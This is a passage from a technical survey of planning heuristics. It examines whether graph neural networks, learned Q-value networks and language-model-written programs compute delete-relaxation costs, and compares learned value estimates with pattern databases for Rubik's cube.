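Value functions seem especially vulnerable to this. A critic normally computes its output as a weighted sum of its last layer's activations, so there is always a direction in those activations that raises or lowers the value. The problem also requires a direction that separates states by their distance from the right-hand end, and even an untrained network might have one. The proof in *Parasite Features* covers yes-or-no features, and a graded quantity such as distance would need a closer fit, but the basic danger is the same.

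Several checks reduce the risk. The deletion test removes the activations that supposedly hold R and measures whether the network's ordinary value estimates get worse. It isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Researchers can also train the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the network, and train another for a decoy, such as a relaxation that ignores a random half of the deletions. If the decoy fits as well as the delete relaxation, the match is not evidence that the network computes the delete relaxation. A third check is to test the mapping on larger problems than those it was trained on. The 2025 proof guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

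Sutter and colleagues also propose a geometric check. They moved the activations to many points across the two dimensions the mapping used and recorded the output at each point. For a real feature (singular and plural subjects with ordinary verb agreement), the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. For false features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

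### Swapping the goal

A planner's heuristic takes the goal as an input, so for each new goal it solves a new relaxed problem and returns a new estimate. If a network computes its value this way, changing the goal should change the value by the amount the relaxation predicts, even for goals not used in training.

If the robot is in cell 3 and the goal changes from visiting cells 1 and 5 to visiting cells 2 and 5, the true cost falls from 6 to 4 and h⁺ falls from 4 to 3. An experimenter can change the goal in the input or copy the activations that represent the goal from one run into another. In either case, a new value near 3 rather than 4 would be evidence for a relaxation. A fall in the value would not be enough, since any competent estimate of distance would also fall.

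Many trained agents have only ever had one goal and take no goal as input, so this test cannot be used on them in its simple form. Where it can be used, it distinguishes a network that computes a simplified problem's costs for the current goal from one that has stored those costs for a single goal, which the tests of values and errors cannot do. A pattern database stores distances to one goal, and if the goal changes, it keeps returning distances to the old one until someone rebuilds it. A network could similarly have the costs fixed in its weights during training. It would then match the relaxation's values and errors on its usual goal but fail as soon as the goal changed.

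## Graph networks trained to estimate plan length

A planner computes its heuristic from the rules of the problem, the current state and the goal. Graph networks for planning can take all three as input, and researchers train them to estimate the length of the shortest plan. Such a network could therefore solve a relaxed problem from scratch in every state, as a planner does. Researchers have proved many results about which heuristics these networks can and cannot represent, but they know much less about what trained networks compute.

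### From a planning problem to a graph

*Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2024) turns planning problems into graphs for a planner called GOOSE. Its simplest graph has one node for every fact and one for every action. Labelled edges connect each action to its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Each node starts with three yes-or-no values that show whether it is a fact, whether that fact is true now, and whether it belongs to the goal. The five-cell corridor, with its ten facts and eight moves, becomes a graph of 18 nodes and 32 edges.

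A message-passing network then updates the numbers on the nodes. In each layer, it combines the numbers of each node's neighbors using an operation that ignores their order (a maximum, a sum or an average), and computes the node's new numbers from the result and the node's old numbers. All nodes share the same weights, so a trained network can run on a graph of any size. After the last layer, the network combines the numbers from all the nodes into a single estimate of plan length.

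This resembles the way a planner computes h_max and h_add. Both heuristics repeatedly update a cost for every fact from the costs of neighboring facts, then take the largest goal cost (h_max) or the sum of the goal costs (h_add). The first theorem of Chen and colleagues is that a message-passing network can imitate the whole calculation. Their construction for h_max works as follows:

1. The first layer writes 0 on every fact that is true now and a large number B, standing for infinity, on every other fact.
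2. In the next layer, each action node takes the largest number among its preconditions.
3. In the layer after that, each fact node takes the smallest number among the actions that add it, plus 1, unless its old number is lower.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the costs stop changing. A last layer then sets everything except the goal facts to zero, and the final step takes the maximum.

For h_add, the action nodes and the final step add the costs instead. In the corridor, with the robot in cell 3, the first round assigns a cost of 1 to visiting cells 2 and 4, and the second assigns a cost of 2 to visiting cells 1 and 5. The construction needs 2L + 2 layers for L rounds, so six layers are enough for these two rounds.

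The theorem requires fixing the number of rounds, the largest heuristic value and the acceptable error in advance. One set of weights then works for every problem within those limits.

The theorem also shows only that some choice of weights lets a graph network implement a relaxation, which is not evidence that training finds those weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the true cost h*, and it does not favor h_max over other ways of reaching a good estimate. GOOSE's main experiments used networks with eight layers, enough for three rounds of the construction, and those networks averaged over neighbors, which the proof does not cover.

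### A network that receives only the relaxed problem

An earlier network, STRIPS-HGN, leaves out the delete lists. Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2019), in *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks*, represented each action as a single edge from all its preconditions to all the facts it adds. The network's input is therefore exactly the delete relaxation, but its training target was h*, taken from optimal plans. The network applies the same message-passing block ten times.

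Such a network doesn't have to output the length of the shortest relaxed plan. In the ball-carrying Gripper task with an even number n of balls, the shortest plan has 3n − 1 actions and the shortest relaxed plan has 2n + 1, because the relaxation leaves out the trips back. STRIPS-HGN's input doesn't show that a robot leaves one room when it enters another, but a network trained on Gripper plans could still learn to count three actions per ball, because that fits the training data.

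STRIPS-HGN cannot distinguish two problems that differ only in their deletions. Chen and colleagues show this in their second theorem with a small example. Two facts must be true at the end, and the first already is. One action makes the second fact true but the first one false, and another action restores the first. The real plan takes two actions, while the relaxed plan takes one. STRIPS-HGN must give this problem and its relaxed version the same value, but a network on GOOSE's grounded graphs can give them different values. The theorem also shows that GOOSE's networks can make every distinction that STRIPS-HGN can.

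In the test with the self-closing doors, an experimenter adds deletions and checks whether the value changes. STRIPS-HGN doesn't receive the delete lists, so it would pass no matter what it had learned. The test is therefore informative only for networks that receive these lists.

On the 8-puzzle, Shen and colleagues found that search with STRIPS-HGN expanded fewer states than search with h_max, h_add or LM-cut, another admissible estimate based on the delete relaxation. Its plans were also closer to optimal than those found with h_add. They then trained it only on Gripper and an air-travel domain and tested it on Blocksworld, where it solved 88% of problems with four to eight blocks and expanded fewer states than h_max. Since it had not trained on Blocksworld, it must have learned something that carries over between domains. These problems were easy, though, since a search with no heuristic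 solved all of them.

### Problems that a graph network cannot tell apart

Chen and colleagues' other three theorems are negative results. The most important is that no message-passing network on any of their graphs can compute h⁺ or h* for every problem.

The proof uses two problems that have different costs but look the same to the network. In a version with keys and doors, two keys lie on a table and the goal is to open two doors. Picking up a key and opening a door each take one action. In the first problem, each key fits both keyholes of its own door and doesn't fit the other door. In the second, each door has one keyhole for each key, so either key opens both doors. The first problem takes four actions and the second takes three, because one key is enough.

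A message-passing network compares neighborhoods, which are identical in the two problems. One action picks up each key, two actions use it, and two actions open each door. Every key node therefore gets the same numbers in both problems, and so does every door node, so the network must output the same estimate. The heuristics h_max and h_add can't tell the problems apart either, because h_max is 2 and h_add is 4 for both.

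No action in this example deletes anything, so h⁺ equals h*. The network has difficulty with steps that serve several goals at once, which h_add also gets wrong.

The fifth theorem shows that the networks can't reliably approximate plan length either. It expands the two problems to n keys and n doors, with n − 1 actions needed to obtain each key. The total is n² actions if every door needs its own key, and 2n − 1 if any key opens every door. With n = 10, the totals are 100 and 19, so a network that gives both problems the same value is wrong by at least 40 on one of them. With a large enough n, the error exceeds any fixed bound, and any percentage bound below 100%.

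The remaining theorem concerns GOOSE's lifted graph, which is much smaller because it has nodes for the general rules ("move from x to y"), the objects, and the facts that are true now or in the goal, rather than a node for every possible action. On this graph a network cannot even compute h_max or h_add in general. The proof again uses a pair of problems. In both, an action can turn a Q-link between two objects into a W-link, and the goal is a W-link from each object to the other. The existing Q-links run from each object to the other in the first problem, which two actions solve, and from each object to itself in the second, which has no plan. In both cases each object sends one Q-link and receives one, so the network cannot distinguish the two problems.

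The Weisfeiler–Leman test is the standard way to check how much such pairs matter in practice. It gives each node a color and repeatedly recolors it according to the colors around it. If two graphs end up with the same colors, no ordinary message-passing network can separate them. *Return to Tradition* (2024) proves that, on its own planning graph, networks and this test separate exactly the same problems. In *WLPlan* (2024), the test separated every pair of training states in 7 of 10 competition domains.

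Results vary with the encoding and the test. According to *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024), Horčík and Šír checked whether networks with random weights gave equal outputs for pairs of states with different true costs. They found such conflicts in Rovers but not in Blocksworld, Logistics or Satellite. The paper's own test, which looks for conflicts between any two states that differ in structure, gave the opposite pattern.

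The theorems therefore rule out a network that computes h⁺ for every planning problem. They leave open whether a network can compute h⁺, or even h*, within one domain.

### When counting facts is enough

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, looked for domains where h* has a simple formula. They relied on a known correspondence between graph networks and a logic that allows only two variables but includes counting. If a formula in this logic gives h*, a graph network should be able to represent h*.

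One of their examples is a Blocksworld task in which the only goal is to clear a particular block. If k blocks are stacked on it and the robot's hand is empty, the true cost is

h* = 2k − 1

because the robot must lift each block and put each one down except the last. In the delete relaxation, the hand remains empty after the robot has lifted a block, so nothing ever needs putting down and h⁺ = k. With five blocks on top, h* is 9 and h⁺ is 5. Both formulas just count blocks, and the true one is hardly more complicated than the relaxed one. A network trained on true costs has no reason to learn the relaxation here.

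In Rovers, by contrast, each rover has its own map, so a formula for the distance needs three variables, one each for the rover, its position and the next position. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained networks on h* in both kinds of domain and obtained optimal policies where two variables suffice but not where three are needed.

The GOOSE experiments fit this picture. The researchers trained separate networks for each domain on optimal plans for small problems, then tested them on larger ones. They also trained networks on many other domains and tested them on domains they had never met. A selection of the results, in problems solved within ten minutes each:

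| Domain (number of problems) | No heuristic | h_FF | GOOSE, grounded graph | GOOSE, lifted graph | GOOSE, grounded, trained on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (90) | 0 | 19 | 0 | 62 | 9 |
| Ferry (90) | 0 | 90 | 32 | 88 | 28 |
| Gripper (18) | 1 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 5 |
| Sokoban (90) | 74 | 90 | 31 | 34 | 45 |
| VisitSome (90) | 3 | 26 | 72 | 65 | 73 |

In most domains the lifted graph gave the best estimates, some of them close to perfect even on problems much larger than those in training. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the lifted graph labels each fact with its kind, such as "ball in room", and that in some domains the number of facts of each kind is enough to work out h*. The grounded graphs don't have these labels. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) likewise reports that graphs without them can distinguish fewer problems.

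So the most successful network was the one that provably cannot compute h_max or h_add in general. It might still match them within a single domain. But where its estimates are nearly perfect and h⁺ is too low, its errors differ from those of the relaxation.

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, has no such shortcut. The lifted network solved 34 problems there and h_FF solved 90, partly because the network was slow. GOOSE expanded fewer states than a search with no heuristic, but took so long on each state that it solved fewer problems than that search.

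The networks trained on other domains are the more interesting place to look for a relaxation, because a quantity that is useful to count in one domain may be useless in the next. For these networks, the grounded graph, on which they can represent h_max and h_add, was the best choice overall. On Blocksworld and Sokoban, networks using this graph even did better when trained on other domains than when trained on the test domain. But the cross-domain training set was also much more varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing domains.

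These networks also underestimated h* in Gripper, Spanner and Sokoban. Relaxations err in the same direction, but the paper compares the estimates only with h*. In Gripper, the growth of the estimates per ball would help show whether they follow h⁺, which grows by two actions per ball, or h*, which grows by three. A network that was not trained on long plans may also underestimate h* because it fails to output large enough numbers.

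### Solving 488-block problems without search

The results above are from 2024 or earlier. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, got much further by training a network without giving it optimal plans. The network estimates Q-values, each of which is the value of taking a particular action in a particular state and then acting as well as possible.

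Training starts with uninformative Q-values. A search guided by them tries to solve small training problems, ranking each option by the number of steps taken so far plus twice the estimated number remaining. The training algorithm then moves each action's Q-value towards a target of 1 plus the lowest Q-value in the next state. When the search finds a plan, the algorithm also caps the target for each step at the remaining length of that plan. Better Q-values make later searches faster, and those searches supply new training data.

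The network's input includes the facts that are currently true, the goal facts, and the names and objects of the actions available now, but not the preconditions or effects of those actions. The network therefore cannot get a relaxed problem from its input and solve it. If it uses a relaxation, its weights must encode the rules of the relaxed problem.

The largest Blocksworld problem in training had 29 blocks. The largest test problem had 488 blocks and an example solution of 1,786 steps. The trained network solved all 90 test problems without search, by taking the action with the best Q-value at every step. The table gives the percentage of the 90 test problems solved in each domain of the 2023 planning competition. The planners in the middle three columns use the same search with different heuristics, and LAMA is a strong conventional planner.

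| Domain | Network, no search | Search with network | Search with h_FF | Search with h_max | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 | 12 | 3 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Ferry | 87 | 77 | 67 | 6 | 78 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Miconic | 100 | 98 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 31 | 6 | 79 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 67 | 6 | 100 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 34 | 23 | 44 |
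| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 | 34 | 7 | 77 |

The network also did well on puzzles of fixed size. On a set of 1,000 Sokoban problems with four boxes, it solved 681 without search and all of them with search, expanding 207 states on average, compared with 3,150 for LAMA. On The Witness, a path-drawing puzzle, it solved 667 of 1,000 problems without search and all of them with search. In PushWorld, which resembles Sokoban with irregular shapes, it solved 93 of 200 problems without search and all 200 with it, and 48 of 63 on a harder level it had not trained on. But it failed completely on the 24-puzzle, the 5 × 5 sliding-tile game, because the search never found a solution to learn from.

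The network is clearly not a copy of h_FF. On the Blocksworld problems that both heuristics solved, the search expanded an average of 29 states with the network and 2,159 with h_FF. Plans found with the network also averaged 29 steps, so the search expanded no states off the plan. On Satellite, h_FF did better, with 24 states expanded compared to 234 with the network. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the network's poor results on Rovers and Satellite to the known limits on what graph networks can distinguish.

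Long problems would also be hard to solve by following h⁺ without search. Suppose the corridor robot has moved from cell 3 to cell 2 and still has to visit both ends. h⁺ is 4 whether the robot moves on to cell 1 or turns back to cell 3, so it can't be used to choose between them. The true remaining cost is 4 from cell 1 and 6 from cell 3. An agent that never searches needs something other than h⁺ to make choices like this correctly.

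But an agent can solve a problem without search even if its values are inaccurate. At each step it only compares the actions available in one state, so adding 50 to every estimate in that state would not change its choice. A search compares estimates from different states, so they all need to be on the same scale. On Blocksworld, adding search lowered the success rate from 100% to 79%. The paper attributes this to the huge number of actions in the large test problems and to values that rank local actions well but become unreliable as global estimates when problems grow. A relaxation is less prone to this unreliability because a planner recomputes it from the rules each time.

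In the Spanner domain, an agent collects spanners on a one-way walk and needs them later to tighten nuts. Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that the network succeeds by picking up every spanner it passes, which is wasteful but reliable. If so, the network solves larger problems by repeating this behavior rather than by using a heuristic from a simplified problem.

### Learning a correction to a relaxation

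Some researchers give the network a relaxation heuristic and train it to output only the difference between the heuristic's estimate and the true cost. The size of that difference shows how much there is to learn beyond the relaxation.

An early result fits the idea, but the network had only learned to pass on one of its input features. In *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics*, Gomoluch, Alrajeh and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on a few simple features of each state, including the number of unsatisfied goals. On the Transport domain, the network's output was essentially that number, which is the exact cost of a very crude relaxation in which actions have no preconditions or deletions and each achieves one goal. Networks that received h_FF and details of its relaxed plan performed much better.

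Núñez-Molina and colleagues compared the options more systematically. They argue that there is no point in training a network to imitate a heuristic that a planner can already compute quickly, since the result is a slower and less accurate copy. They trained on h* instead and used LM-cut, which never exceeds h⁺, as a lower bound. The network outputs a bell curve over possible costs, the method cuts off the part below the bound, and the average of what is left becomes the estimate. If the peak lies exactly on the bound, for example, the estimate is about 0.8 standard deviations above it. The table shows the mean squared error on test problems larger than those in training:

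| Domain | h_FF | LM-cut | Network alone | Network with bound | Correction to h_FF, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 22.8 | 25.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.65 |
| Ferry | 9.8 | 11.1 | 141 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Gripper | 9.9 | 15.8 | 68 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VisitAll | 13.9 | 36.4 | 25.3 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

On Blocksworld, the correction reduced the typical error from almost five steps to less than one. As Núñez-Molina and colleagues point out, the corrected network therefore does more than repeat h_FF. Its value estimate contains a relaxation but shows little of the relaxation's error.

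On Ferry, raising the unaided network's estimates to LM-cut wherever they were lower reduced the error from 141 to 10.4. Most of the error therefore came from estimates even lower than the relaxed cost. A network can badly underestimate plan lengths for large problems without any relaxation, which weakens the case that GOOSE's underestimates are a sign of relaxation.

Corrections can also reduce the number of problems solved. Gehring and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning and tested them on 250 Blocksworld and 250 Logistics problems, among other domains, averaging the results over 20 training runs. On Blocksworld, the correction raised the number solved from 126 to 187 with h_add and from 87 to 104 with h_FF. On Logistics, it lowered the number solved with h_FF from 243 to 80. Betz and Helmert found h⁺ to be far too low on Blocksworld but exact on the task shown earlier from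 Logistics, the package-delivery domain. The correction seems to help where the relaxation leaves something out and otherwise to add noise.

A relaxation can influence training without appearing in the network. *Neural Network Heuristics for Classical Planning* (Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann, 2020) trained ordinary networks on plans found by a search that used h_FF. These are plans for the original problem, not the relaxed one, so their lengths can never be below h*. The networks tended to guide the search better than h_FF, though they were slower to run and learned nothing useful in three of ten domains.

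In *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026) kept a set of abstractions fixed, each of which ignores part of the problem, and trained a network only to combine them. Adding up their solution costs can overestimate h*, because one action may count in several abstractions. To prevent this, the network divides each action's cost among the abstractions, and its final layer ensures that the shares add up to no more than the original cost.

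If the robot in cell 3 of the corridor must visit cells 4 and 5, the separate costs of 1 and 2 add up to 3, but the true cost is 2. Splitting the shared first step equally gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The sum never exceeds h*, however badly the network chooses the shares. Barral and colleagues describe their heuristic as the first machine-learned one guaranteed to be admissible. They designed it to be the exact cost of a set of simplified problems.

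### What the trained weights contain

There is little direct evidence about the internals of the networks that learned without such help. Shen and colleagues considered it unfeasible to work out exactly what a network computes, but Ståhlberg and colleagues reported a close match between the features their networks learned and those needed to write h* as a formula. In domains like the block-clearing task, this match is evidence against a relaxation, because the formula for h* includes the put-down actions that the relaxation omits. However, their domains were deliberately easy, with goals that usually consist of a single fact. A network would have most use for a relaxation in problems with many interacting goals, for which no short formula is likely to exist.

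Graph networks are unusually well suited to the swap experiment because the construction for h_max and h_add predicts where each intermediate cost will be. In that construction, the node for a fact holds the fact's current cost after each round. In the corridor, the distance to the right-hand end would be on the node for visited(5), so a researcher could copy that node's numbers from one run into another. The best networks to test are those trained on many domains with grounded graphs, since they cannot rely on a formula that works for only one domain.

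## Heuristics that language models write as programs

A language model can write a heuristic as an ordinary program. Readers can then see from the code which parts of the problem the heuristic leaves out, without probes or swaps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that such programs can guide a planner better than standard heuristics.

For each domain, they asked a language model 25 times for a heuristic written as a Python function. The prompt contained the rules of the domain, example problems, parts of the planner's code and hand-written heuristics for two other domains, Gripper and Logistics. They ran a greedy best-first search with each function on a set of training problems, kept the function that solved the most, and tested it on larger problems from the same domain. Selecting functions this way rewards those that lead a search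 to the goal, but not accurate estimates, because greedy best-first search only uses the order in which a heuristic ranks the states.

The test set had 720 problems from eight domains. Using heuristic functions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, the Python planner Pyperplan solved 373 of them, compared with 243 using h_FF. Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, solved only 324 with the best traditional heuristic. A learned baseline, trained on graphs of planning problems, solved 371.

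Others have since extended the approach. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) applies it to planning that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2026) applies it to problems that are hard to express in standard planning languages.

### Digging out one block at a time

DeepSeek R1's function for Blocksworld goes through the blocks and compares the position of each with its position in the goal. For every misplaced block, it counts the blocks on top and adds

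2 × (number of blocks on top + 1)

If the robot's hand is holding a block, the function adds 1, because that block only needs to be put down. Moving any other block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down, and the robot must first move everything on top of it.

Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. The goal is the reverse order, with A on the table, B on A and C on B. All three blocks are misplaced, so the function returns 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. The true cost is 6, because the robot can move A to the table, B onto A and C onto B. The function counts A's two actions three times, once for A and once for each block below it, and B's two actions twice. For a tower of n blocks in reverse order, it returns n(n + 1), while the true cost is 2n. With ten blocks, it returns 110 instead of 20.

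The estimates along the best plan, shown whenever the hand is empty, are:

| Actions taken | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h* | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| h⁺ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| h_add | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1's function | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The function overcounts shared work much as h_add does. It is not admissible. It is also not consistent, since it falls by 6 over two actions that cost 2. The overcounting may help a greedy search. Putting a block on a pile raises the estimate by 2 for every misplaced block in that pile, which discourages the search from building on piles that the robot will have to take apart.

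The function can also underestimate the cost, because it never checks whether a block's destination is free. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. Two blocks are misplaced and nothing is on top of them, so the function returns 4. The true cost is 6, because one block has to be put on the table while the other moves. h⁺ is also 4 here, since without deletions the hand can hold both blocks at once.

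### A separate trip for every nut

In the Spanner domain, the worker walks one way to a gate and can use each spanner on only one of the loose nuts there. DeepSeek R1's function assigns each loose nut the nearest spanner that is still free and adds up the distances.

This counts a separate walk for each nut, even though the worker can carry several spanners on one walk. Suppose the worker and three spanners are five steps from the gate, where there are three loose nuts. The shortest plan takes 11 actions: three pick-ups, five steps and three tightenings. The function counts the five steps once for each nut, so the distances alone add up to 15. h_add also counts the walk three times and gives a total of 21.

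But the function keeps a constraint that the delete relaxation drops. Tightening a nut deletes the fact that the spanner is usable. The relaxed problem ignores this deletion, so one spanner is enough for all the nuts, and h⁺ is 9. Picking up a second spanner doesn't shorten the relaxed plan, so h_FF doesn't guide the search towards doing so, and the search may reach the gate with too few. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) repeated the 25-candidate method with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. The function Gemini wrote solved 66 of 90 Spanner problems, and h_FF solved 30.

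Both of DeepSeek R1's functions split the problem into one subproblem per block or nut and add up the estimates. The Manhattan distance for sliding tiles does the same with tiles, but it never overestimates, because each move shifts only one tile. In Blocksworld and Spanner, one action can help solve several subproblems, and the sum then counts it more than once.

### Programs that a planner can follow without searching

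A greedy search can recover from a misleading estimate by going back to an earlier state. Pereira and colleagues wanted heuristics that work without this backtracking. Their planner uses hill climbing, which moves to any neighboring state with a lower estimate and fails if there is none. They call a heuristic direct if hill climbing with it can never get stuck.

They check each program on the training problems. When they find a state with no lower-valued neighbor, they send the language model that state, along with the estimates for it and its neighbors, and ask for a new program. This process took an average of 3.4 programs per domain, instead of 25.

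One example is the swap of A and C. An early program counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4. It also penalized holding a block whose destination was not ready, so lifting either block raised the estimate to 5 and the planner got stuck. The final program builds a graph of which misplaced blocks are in each other's way and adds 2 when it finds a cycle. The estimate is now 6 before the first lift and 5 after it, and both numbers are exact. This change restores a constraint that the delete relaxation ignores. A planner following h⁺ would also get stuck, since h⁺ is 4 both in the starting state and after either lift.

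The table shows how many of 900 test problems each kind of heuristic solved. The results for the repaired programs are averages over three runs.

| Heuristic | Greedy search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| h_FF | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 programs | 573 | 430 |
| Program repaired with feedback on unsolved problems | 573 | 412 |
| Program repaired until direct | not tested | 623 |

Ordinary feedback about unsolved problems did not make programs better at hill climbing, so the improvement came from the requirement that they be direct. Although the test problems were much larger than the training problems, only one of 2,700 test runs failed because the planner got stuck. The other failed runs hit the time limit.

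The drop in h_FF from 298 to 30 fits the corridor example, in which an agent that never searches cannot choose its next step by h⁺ alone. Training such an agent to succeed should therefore favor values that reflect at least some of the constraints that h⁺ ignores.

### Programs with a proof of admissibility

A* search needs a different guarantee, admissibility. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for all 13 domains tested, each with a Lean proof that the heuristic is consistent. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof. The average cost was about $17 per domain.

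By the shortcut argument, every consistent heuristic is the exact cost of some relaxed problem, so these programs had to be relaxations in that weak sense. The constraints they drop are more interesting, and differ from domain to domain.

In Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers between floors, the program adds

- 2 for each waiting passenger, who must get in and out,
- 1 for each passenger already inside, and
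- 1 for each floor where the elevator still has to stop, not counting the current one.

This is exactly h⁺. A relaxed plan needs each of these actions once and no others, because in the relaxation the elevator remains at every floor it has visited. As in the corridor, both h⁺ and the program leave out the trip back. If the elevator is on floor 1 and a passenger on floor 2 wants to go to floor 1, the program returns 3, but the true cost is 4.

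The Spanner program adds the number of loose nuts, the number of spanners the worker still needs to pick up, and the distance to the gate. In the earlier example, this gives the correct value, 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. The formula is always exact when there is one worker on a one-way path with enough spanners ahead, so it does not simplify the problem. The program also detects when too few usable spanners remain, and the search then abandons that state. LeanPlan solved 72 of 90 Spanner problems, compared with 30 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that combines many abstractions.

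The Sokoban program ignores all other boxes when it calculates the cost of moving a box, much as Pearl's imagined puzzle lets tiles move on top of each other. The Blocksworld program returns the correct value of 6 for the reversed tower, but returns 4 for the swap because it misses the extra moves. In other cases it counts some moves that the delete relaxation omits. If the robot has to put a block aside, move the block beneath it and then put the first block back, the program counts the extra lift and put-down. The delete relaxation does not, because in it the first block never stops being on top of the second.

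The same language model, given the same instructions, therefore produced the delete relaxation in one domain, the exact cost in another and a relaxation about boxes in a third. A researcher who tested a network only for the delete relaxation could easily miss a different simplification.

LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 problems from the 2023 planning competition, and Scorpion solved 221, though Scorpion solved more in four of the ten domains. In Sokoban, Scorpion also expanded fewer states on most problems, presumably because its abstractions capture some of the ways boxes block each other.

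Abstractions provide another way to guarantee admissibility. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that only choose which facts to keep. A planner then builds pattern databases from those facts and combines them without overestimating, however poor the choice. The programs solved 61 of 210 problems, while the best systematic method solved 75. Without the Miconic domain, the programs solved 57 and the systematic method 55. Replacing the chosen non-goal facts with random ones reduced the programs' total to 41, so the language model's choice of what to ignore was much better than chance.

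### Memory, hints and hidden computation

These programs are weak evidence that a system trained on planning problems would learn to use relaxation on its own. DeepSeek R1's prompt included two hand-written heuristics, which may have influenced the style of the functions it wrote. Language models also learn from the planning literature, which includes decades of work on relaxations.

Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, found a clear case of such recall. They had language models repeatedly rewrite a heuristic meant for any planning problem, and kept the versions that performed well. In some runs, the starting program gave no guidance and the models did not see the code of h_FF. The best program from these runs was still a version of h_FF, and Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorized the algorithm. The program extends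 h_FF with a penalty that applies when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same part of the state, a sign that they might interfere with each other in the real problem. It solved 368 of 720 test problems, more than any of the 19 standard heuristics they tested. The best of those, h_add, solved 352.

The paper also describes two programs that are not variants of h_FF. They start with how far each part of the state is from its goal value, considered largely on its own, and then add weights or penalties for the ways the parts depend on each other. These programs also begin with a simplified problem, and Gestrin and Seipp believe the designs are new.

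LeanPlan's three new domains are a better test of whether the model relied on memory, because nobody had published them before the experiment. In one of them, Orrery, each action turns one wheel of a clockwork forward by one position and a connected wheel back by one. The model's program adds up how far each wheel is from its goal position and halves the total, since one action moves two wheels. It ignores which wheels are connected and the fact that they turn in opposite directions. Across the three domains, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 problems and Scorpion solved 51. The model cannot have memorized these formulas, although it could have learned the general technique from the literature. The demand for a proof also pushed the model towards lower bounds.

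A program written by a language model is also different from the computation inside the model. GPT-5.6 Sol can write a formula that equals h⁺ in Miconic without its activations representing the value of h⁺ for any particular state, just as a person can write down a formula without calculating its value.

Language models can now also plan without writing a heuristic. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed leading planners on standard competition problems when it wrote the plans itself, some of them several hundred steps long. It remained competitive when random strings replaced all the meaningful names, so it does not depend on recognizing words such as "block" or "spanner". If the model estimates distances to the goal while it writes a plan, the programs in this section do not show how, and finding out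 would require the same probes and swaps as for any other network.

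## Rubik's cube and sliding-tile solvers compared with pattern databases

Rubik's cube and the sliding-tile puzzles allow an unusually direct comparison between trained value functions and heuristics from simplified problems. Researchers have built strong pattern databases for both kinds of puzzle, and optimal solvers can find the length of the shortest solution from many positions. We can therefore compare a network's errors in estimating that length with those of a pattern database.

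### How the tables are built

The cube's movable pieces are eight corners with three stickers each and twelve edges with two. Corners only move to corner positions, and edges to edge positions. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used this to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes. His largest table ignores the edges and stores the number of twists that each arrangement of the corners needs. There are 8! × 3⁷ = 88,179,840 of these arrangements, compared with 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions of the whole cube. The program fills the table by working outward from the solved corners one twist at a time. No arrangement needs more than 11 twists, so the table fits into 42 MB. Two smaller tables cover six edges each.

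Any solution to the whole cube also solves the corners, so the corner cost never exceeds the true cost. The same holds for the cost from each edge table, but the sum of the three costs can exceed the true cost. Turning one face of a solved cube moves four corners and four edges. If those edges are split between the two edge tables, all three tables give a cost of 1 and the sum is 3, although one turn solves the cube. Korf therefore used the largest of the three values.

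This maximum averages 8.9 twists, while the ten random cubes Korf solved needed 16 to 18. The heuristic is only about half the true distance, and the search generated between 3.7 billion and a trillion positions per cube. Korf suggested that the number of positions generated is roughly the total number of positions of the puzzle divided by the number of table entries. Grumser (2022) found that this relationship still held with nearly a terabyte of tables.

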